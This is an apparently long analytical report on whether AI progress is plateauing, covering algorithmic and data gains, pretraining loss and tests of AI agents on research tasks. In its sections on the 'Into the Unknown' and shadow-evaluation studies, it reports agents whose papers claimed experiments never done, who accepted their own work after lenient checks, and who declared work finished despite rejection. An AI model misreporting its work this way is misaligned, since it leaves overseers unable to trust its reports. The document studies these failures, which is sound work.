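The threefold figure is one of several widely differing estimates. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines that estimate and accounts for about 3,360-fold, or 2.25 times a year, most of it from two changes. The move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed about 350-fold, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A better balance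 between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together contributed 2.6-fold. If progress depends on rare changes as large as the transformer, a yearly average is a poor guide to the next few years.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separated the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. But GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute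 as the largest of these models. Patel and Han think that much of the value of new model designs is that they make very large training runs possible, which an experiment of this size cannot detect.

An estimate at the high end comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. The reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year. The paper calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few such models.

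The table shows how many months effective compute would take to grow tenfold at different rates of algorithmic progress. The middle column assumes that compute grows as it did from 2024 to 2026, and the right-hand column assumes that only chips improve.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows 3.7 times a year | Compute grows 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 82 months |
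| 1.9 times | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2.25 times | 13 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 11 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 10 months |

If rapid growth in compute ends but algorithms keep improving, each tenfold gain would take 1.4 to 2 times as long, so progress would clearly slow but not plateau.

The right-hand column may be too optimistic, because some algorithms bring big gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. When compute stops growing quickly, developers also stop getting gains of this kind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the effect has been large over long periods. For very small models, ten years of better algorithms may have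 brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the effect matters little for the near future. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

To test whether better algorithms can make up for scarce compute, a developer could train a new model each year with the same amount of compute. If successive models stopped improving, a plateau would become much more likely.

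### The lull in pretraining

For almost three years, pretraining looked like a method that was running out. OpenAI's own figures, published in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, confirm much of that impression and then contradict it. They measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's own computer code, which the company held back from training. The score is the log-perplexity,

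L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. A more recent model with a score of about 0.76 reaches 47%.

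Most of the improvement in log-perplexity since GPT-4 came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 after almost three years, and that OpenAI's progress between the two therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

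Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and for OpenAI at least that seems right. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. So the figures are evidence against a plateau, but not good evidence of a takeoff.

Caution is warranted because the faster period lasts less than a year, the test covers only code, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. That could distort comparisons with GPT-4 and hide some of the earlier progress, but it does not explain a fall that began two years later.

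The measure will also become harder to interpret. Some of the code is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near the lowest possible score, the line would flatten even if OpenAI is right that small gains there bring large gains in ability. Someone who thinks pretraining is exhausted should therefore name a score that models will not reach. OpenAI expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so such a sceptic could reasonably predict that no base model will score below 0.68.

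### Running out of text

Pretraining has relied mainly on text that people wrote for other people, and the supply grows slowly. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around 2029, about when growth in compute slows. Patel and Han's results suggest this could matter a great deal, because better data brought most of the gains in their experiment. People can filter a fixed collection of text only so many times. Patel and Han say that if synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) adds little, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall, but they have no particular reason to expect this and did not test it.

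Mathematics and coding have a substitute for human data, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model writes many problems and solutions, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the developer trains the next model on them. Reinforcement learning also benefits from easy checking, because a practice environment can score every attempt. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours this way, without learning from human games.

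Training still requires a good deal of work from human experts. If a model never succeeds at a task, training has no successes to reinforce, so developers first buy worked examples. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits the work. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He said companies that try to expand too quickly "just produce slop."

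If AI could learn from much less data, the shortage would matter less. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Davidson argues in the Transformer article that humans prove far more efficient learning is possible, and he expects automated researchers to figure it out fairly quickly. But the human example doesn't show how to build such a system or how long that would take.

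METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold up progress in the next 12 months, Infobae reports. The finding is useful because METR had access to unpublished records, but its staff changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times and have little confidence in the conclusion. According to TheZvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders cannot check it.

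The argument that training data will run out concerns 2028 and later, beyond a 12-month outlook. If pretraining scores were still improving at the 2026 rate in 2030, synthetic data or more efficient learning would have made up for the shortage.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks is enough

Even with plenty of compute and data, today's methods might teach the wrong skills. Thane Ruthenis argued this in *A Bear Case*, a forum post from early 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable at fixed tasks but to help little where answers are hard to check. On his view, a model can solve only the kinds of problems whose solutions are in its training data, and slight variations on them. It often fails at tasks very similar to ones it can do, where a person would usually succeed. He thought long projects were especially hard for models because each step takes them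 further from anything they have seen.

Ruthenis predicted that larger models up to GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps", and that longer reasoning would probably not lead to AI solving mathematics. He wrote that if it did, his other predictions might be wrong too. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI systems have since produced hundreds of important mathematical results, including a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

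Ruthenis did not define what it would mean to solve mathematics, but these results are closer to his exception than to his forecast. He also doubted that faster proofs would change how mathematicians think, because nobody can easily check whether a new concept is worth having, and the results do not refute this. Ord, whom Patel quotes, likewise sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. An AI system that ran a productive research programme for months in an area unlike its training tasks would refute Ruthenis's view.

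Several well-known researchers share the doubt but make different claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said before he left Meta in 2025 that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling ended in 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research. Both claims are about scale alone, so they allow for rapid progress if someone finds a better method. They would be wrong if larger versions of today's models, with no important new idea, could do a laboratory's research. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

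Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, was "still a decade away". He also called the remaining problems tractable, so he expects progress to take a long time but not to stall. If AI could do a leading laboratory's research before 2030, that would be strong evidence against his estimate, although AI might reach that point before it reaches general intelligence.

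*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) raises an objection about what happens after AI research has been automated. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Models can learn programming from the code that programmers leave behind, but for most other jobs the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reading every biography of a president does not give a model experience of winning an election. More efficient learning does not help if the relevant data does not exist, and Reed thinks simulation cannot create it, because nobody inside a data centre knows how customers, voters or enemies will respond.

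Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. An isolated laboratory could improve its models against benchmarks for a year and then find that the gains disappear outside the laboratory. Reed gives the example of SWE-bench, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

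His argument is mainly about what would happen after AI research is automated, and AI could do all of OpenAI's research without knowing how to run a hospital. But he told Transformer that AI research has the same problem, because it depends on skills that take experience to learn, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Recording it would take months, and the first attempts would probably fail. Davidson replies that a system that learns many digital skills quickly has probably found a general way of learning that it could apply elsewhere. A model that became excellent at a practical job soon after its release, with almost no data from that job, would support Davidson against Reed.

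Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote the most detailed account of why AI research resists this kind of training, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). Systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, improved so much because they dealt only with the game and its score was always clear. Some parts of AI research are like that, including getting a training score to fall, but Lambert thinks those parts were not what held progress back. Researchers also study their data, form intuitions and start large experiments on a hunch. In his own group's work on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, and the group could not have found this by improving a score step by step.

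Lambert expected AI to make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration. He suggested that a falling share of compute for research would support his view, because companies would put research ahead of serving customers if more research compute reliably produced faster progress. This evidence would be weak, because a company might also give customers more compute to earn money for the next training run.

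### Which parts of AI research a score can guide

Patel replies that AI research is checkable in the way that matters. He used to think otherwise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he wrote that if developers were really close to AI that learns as people do, their whole approach of training on checkable outcomes was "doomed". Less than a year later, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away.

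Patel now argues that AI research suits AI better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so proofs alone give them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, even if no one can explain why it works. Such recipes can be found through persistence and wide reading. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar comparison in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks a sudden wave of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

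Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that somebody has to define the score first, and that most of the work is finding one that models cannot game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers several candidates: the model's score on text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on material from before 1700. Only some of these would help in daily work, which needs a score that responds to small improvements. Almost every model would fail the relativity test, so that test would rarely show them.

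The parts of the job differ a good deal in how fast and how reliable their scores are.

| Part of the research | Available score | How soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | Running time, with the same output | Almost at once | Rarely |
| Writing and fixing code | Automatic tests | Minutes | Code can pass and still be unacceptable to its maintainers |
| Changing a model's design | Prediction score of a small model | Hours or days | The result may not hold at large scale |
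| Choosing and filtering data | Benchmark results of a small model | Hours or days | Small models gain more from careful filtering than large ones may |
| Shaping a model's behaviour | Benchmarks and human ratings | Days or weeks | Raters may prefer flattery to accuracy |
| Running the largest training run | The finished model | Three months or more | Too few runs to separate good decisions from luck |
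| Choosing a research direction | None until others have built on it | Often years | A good idea may look bad at first |

Patel's reply works well for the first four rows, which cover much of what researchers do each day. He adds that most improvements in pretraining data have come from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. His experiment with Han fits this claim, but the shortage of experts that McIntyre describes suggests the claim is less true of practice environments for reinforcement learning.

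Small experiments can lead an automated researcher to discard a useful algorithm. Davidson explains that an algorithm that helps only at large scale may do nothing for a small model, or even make it worse. The introduction to *Terence Tao*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician, notes that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's older system. Astronomers who judged only by predictions would similarly have rejected the better theory. It is unclear how often AI research presents this kind of choice. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research might improve the method, but that too little data exists to settle the question.

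Lambert's and Ruthenis's objections remain strongest for the last row of the table. Training a very large language model for the first time, or putting large amounts of compute into reasoning, was a bet that no existing score supported. Patel could answer that a laboratory with thousands of tireless automated researchers can try many more bets. That is plausible for experiments that need little compute, but less so for ideas that need a large share of the company's chips, because someone still has to choose which of those to try.

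If Patel and Pachocki are right that AI research resembles mathematics, AI systems should soon find improvements to pretraining that people had missed, and the yearly improvement in models trained with a fixed amount of compute should be larger than it was before 2026. If AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems through 2028 but that yearly improvement stays at its pre-2026 level, AI research is less like mathematics than they think.

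## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

By November 2026, the best AI systems could beat experienced researchers at tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. They had not shown that they could answer an open research question to the standard of a good conference paper. Someone who expects a plateau would predict this gap, but it would also appear if AI were learning the harder parts of research later.

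Early benchmarks tested individual parts of research. RE-Bench tested AI agents on seven machine-learning engineering problems, and PaperBench tested whether they could replicate published AI papers from scratch. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later, according to Anthropic. In more recent experiments, AI systems have attempted problems that nobody had solved.

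### Work with a fixed goal and a score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

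The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because all the models did the same task. The comparison with people shows only how far one person gets in a working day, and a team with several weeks might get much further.

Anthropic also had Claude agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety research. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models the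 size Anthropic sells, so part of the high score may have been specific to the small test models.

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, made-up claims and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt.

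On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the model's result before the new training, and 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero.

The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven.

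This comparison favours the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. When scores are noisy, the highest of 150 is partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human method scored above zero while preserving the model's general ability. A method that worked on most of the benchmarks could still score zero because of one, and the researchers had no chance to find and fix the problem. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct.

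They also ran a fairer test of whether human guidance helps. In 30 new runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. When an agent can measure its progress with a reliable score, an experienced researcher's first suggestion may add little.

Chen and colleagues could run the experiment only because all ten faults already had public benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such check, so AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice.

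### Open questions graded by experts

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, a way to test AI on research that has no score. AI agents work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its authors grade the result. The agents cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues took a research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further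 credit for chips, and access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the only such error was a bug in the agent software, which the team fixed. The papers' authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

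They still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

Both agents gave up their best ideas too early. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly with small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach it wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not be built as hoped.

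The agents also left most of their money unspent. One used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, although both could check their balance at any time. One of them declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The agents made poor use of good criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the system's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

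Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from one model or one piece of software.

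Bias is a more serious concern. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if six days of work had produced nothing worth publishing. But the AI reviewers made similar criticisms, so bias alone probably does not explain the low scores.

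### AI-written papers under peer review

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. The reviewers did not know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

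These successes are weaker evidence than the rejections in the shadow evaluations. A workshop has a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, and its reviewers spend hours reading a paper rather than months working on its question. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that succeed. Sakana AI disclosed all three of its submissions, but one success in three is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 90%.

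Peer review is noisy for human authors too. NeurIPS twice had two separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that a second round of review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a more recent system, a coding agent that picked its own questions within a given area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody has checked those verdicts against human decisions, so they cannot show whether AI-written papers have improved since 2025.

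### A larger test in the natural sciences

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large shadow evaluation, though most of its tasks come from outside AI research. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published work on these ideas. Each scientist also set out what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Nine AI agents saw all of these requirements in advance and attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit.

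None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement. Of these, 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the recorded results. Half of the papers claimed work that the agent had never completed. The table shows the results for five of the nine agents.

| Model | Papers passing the whole integrity check | Integrity requirements met | Scientists' other requirements met |
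|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |

The headline result of zero reflects a harsh standard, because it counts only papers that met every requirement. If a paper had 30 independent requirements and an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them about once in 190 attempts. No human has written papers on these 15 ideas, so it is unclear how often a good scientist would meet every requirement on a first submission. But some of the failures are substantial. Lee and colleagues found that 83 papers missed scientific targets, while many others failed on record-keeping, such as a missing plan file.

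GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Its lead over the other models is less certain because it may have graded its own papers too generously, but even so it gave none of them a passing grade.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results in the final papers. In the larger test, however, nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers reported work that it had not done. One possible reason for the difference is that Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to check the work it delegated, and it caught five false or invented results that way. If so, better supervision between agents could remove many of these errors, but it would not give the agents better ideas.

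The two studies agree on research judgement. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found 34 in which the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but only reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 58 of the attempts, the agent accepted its own work after checks that were too lenient. A given agent's papers were no better when it had spent more time on them.

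### Whether the gap is a limit or a lag

The experiments with and without a score also hold AI to different standards. In the August experiment, people had one attempt and no feedback, while the AI agents had about 150 attempts per fault. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had six days to match work that had taken human teams months. Fairer designs would show a smaller gap between AI's performance on tasks with a score and tasks without one.

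Some signs suggest that the gap is closing. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, met more of the scientists' requirements than GPT-5.6 Sol, from July. The newer Claude models also did better than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents wrote much better papers and reviewed the literature more thoroughly when the model reasoned at length, though the main failures remained.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher's next step turned out to be a detour. It gave Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the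 time in April 2026.

But Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the rates of 64% and 20% applied generally, a model that chose every step would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's steps had room for improvement.

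Better AI reviewers could speed up progress on open research questions. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to recognise good research could supply the score these questions lack, which developers could then use to train agents by reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers noticed the right problems, but the reviewer built into the system rejected every draft. Those rejections don't show that it can recognise good research, which would require evidence that it also accepts good papers.

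The case for a lasting limit is based on similar failures by models from different companies. The models abandoned promising ideas, kept working on poor ones and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, to redesign the agent software to prevent such failures, but its changes did not fix the main problems. METR's November test, in which AI models designed no useful evaluations, fits this pattern.

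Whether a task has a score does not explain every failure. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It is usually clear whether a bug is gone, so a lack of feedback is unlikely to explain these failures. The difficulty may be finding the cause of a bug in a large, unfamiliar system. If later models solve these tasks but still fail at open questions, poor judgement will be a more plausible explanation for the remaining gap.

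The evidence slightly favours a lag over a limit. The recent gains are measurable, whereas the argument for a limit relies on failures by older models that newer ones have surpassed. But most of those gains are in following stated requirements, and an agent could meet every requirement in a brief without learning to recognise which questions are worth asking.

A lasting gap might not stop progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI could do most of that work while people set the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of a leading laboratory's progress depends on open-ended research.

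### What a larger shadow evaluation would need

Two papers are far too few to measure how often AI succeeds at open-ended research. Before the experiment, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". If each paper had that chance and the outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The two rejections would therefore hardly surprise someone who thinks AI can already produce a good paper three times in ten.

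About 30 papers would be enough to distinguish poor performance from fairly good. A system with a true success rate of 10% would have a 97% chance of fewer than seven acceptances, and one with a rate of 40% would have a 98% chance of at least seven. The papers should come from many research groups, because 30 attempts at the same two questions would mostly measure how hard those questions are.

Running each question several times would show how much the results depend on luck. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran each combination of agent and topic three times, producing 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. They also used two kinds of reviewer, one that saw only the manuscript and one that could inspect the underlying work. Inspecting the work matters because a paper can read well and still describe experiments that never took place.

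The test also needs human competitors. Researchers who have not seen the original paper should get the same question, budget and six days, and the graders should not know which papers came from AI. If most of the human papers failed too, the agents' failures would be stronger evidence that six days is too short than that AI can't do the research.

Repeating the test on later models is harder, because the original papers eventually appear online and the models may learn the answers from them. Each round therefore needs new unpublished papers. An older model should also attempt them, to show whether the new questions are easier or harder than the previous ones.

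Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Anthropic limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so a failure by that model would not show what Anthropic's researchers can delegate to the models they use internally.

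## What laboratories' own records show

OpenAI and Anthropic record how their own staff use AI, including models that outsiders cannot test. These records show that AI agents do a large and growing amount of research work, while people still direct it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but most of what METR saw is secret.

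### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Together, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

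Running time is a poor measure of work because an agent can finish a day's coding in minutes or spend hours on a dead end. Spending can mislead too. Technology blogger Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's daily use stayed at around $150 to $165 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect a higher price per word.

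A fall in requests for help is more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over those requests. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay.

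Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had far more computing power by then, so it is unclear from the count how much the agents contributed.

In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were writing more of it and doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. But OpenAI measures that share in tokens, and a research plan might fill one page while the code to carry it out fills hundreds, so the share would be small even if agents did all the planning. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities and judge the results is better evidence of who does the planning.

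### Why success on real tasks looks so low

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

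That last figure means that even if the agents had succeeded at every task of four to eight hours, they would have done fewer than half of them without help. Their 50% horizon for unaided work on these tasks was therefore below eight hours, compared with METR's "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, with little change from January to July.

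The two kinds of horizon measure different things.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite, the same for every model | Whatever researchers asked for at the time |
| Length of a task | For most tasks, the time taken by skilled people new to the project | An AI classifier's estimate |
| Success | An automatic score | The classifier's judgement |
| Human help | None | As much as the researcher chose to give |
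| AI model | One at a time | Whatever staff were using over several months |

Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing different success rates. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 27 minutes at 80% success and nearly five hours at 50%. If success falls with task length in the same way on OpenAI's tasks, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.6 hours. That is within a factor of two of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The gap to the best models of 2026 is much larger, since Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours.

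Familiarity with the project could explain some of the rest. A repair that takes its usual maintainer 15 minutes might take a new hire an hour. If the classifier estimated the maintainer's time, OpenAI would record 15 minutes for a task that METR would record as an hour. Agents also look weaker than they are when a researcher steps in only to save time or because the plan has changed.

The lack of growth is harder to dismiss. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold between January and July. Naam's flat line could mean that this growth does not carry over to real research. It could also mean that researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, so a typical 15-minute request in July was more demanding than one in January. OpenAI's report of rising success rates fits the second explanation slightly better, but its published account does not settle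 which is right. Giving an old and a new model the same past requests, without help, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Code at Anthropic, and what it is worth

Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People now struggle to review all that code, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The share is weak evidence of who decided what to write. It is also close to its maximum, so it could barely rise even if AI's contribution to research doubled.

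The volume of code may be more informative. A simple economic model shows how Kwa could get from eight times as much merged code to more than twice as much output per researcher:

Y = C^s · R^(1−s)

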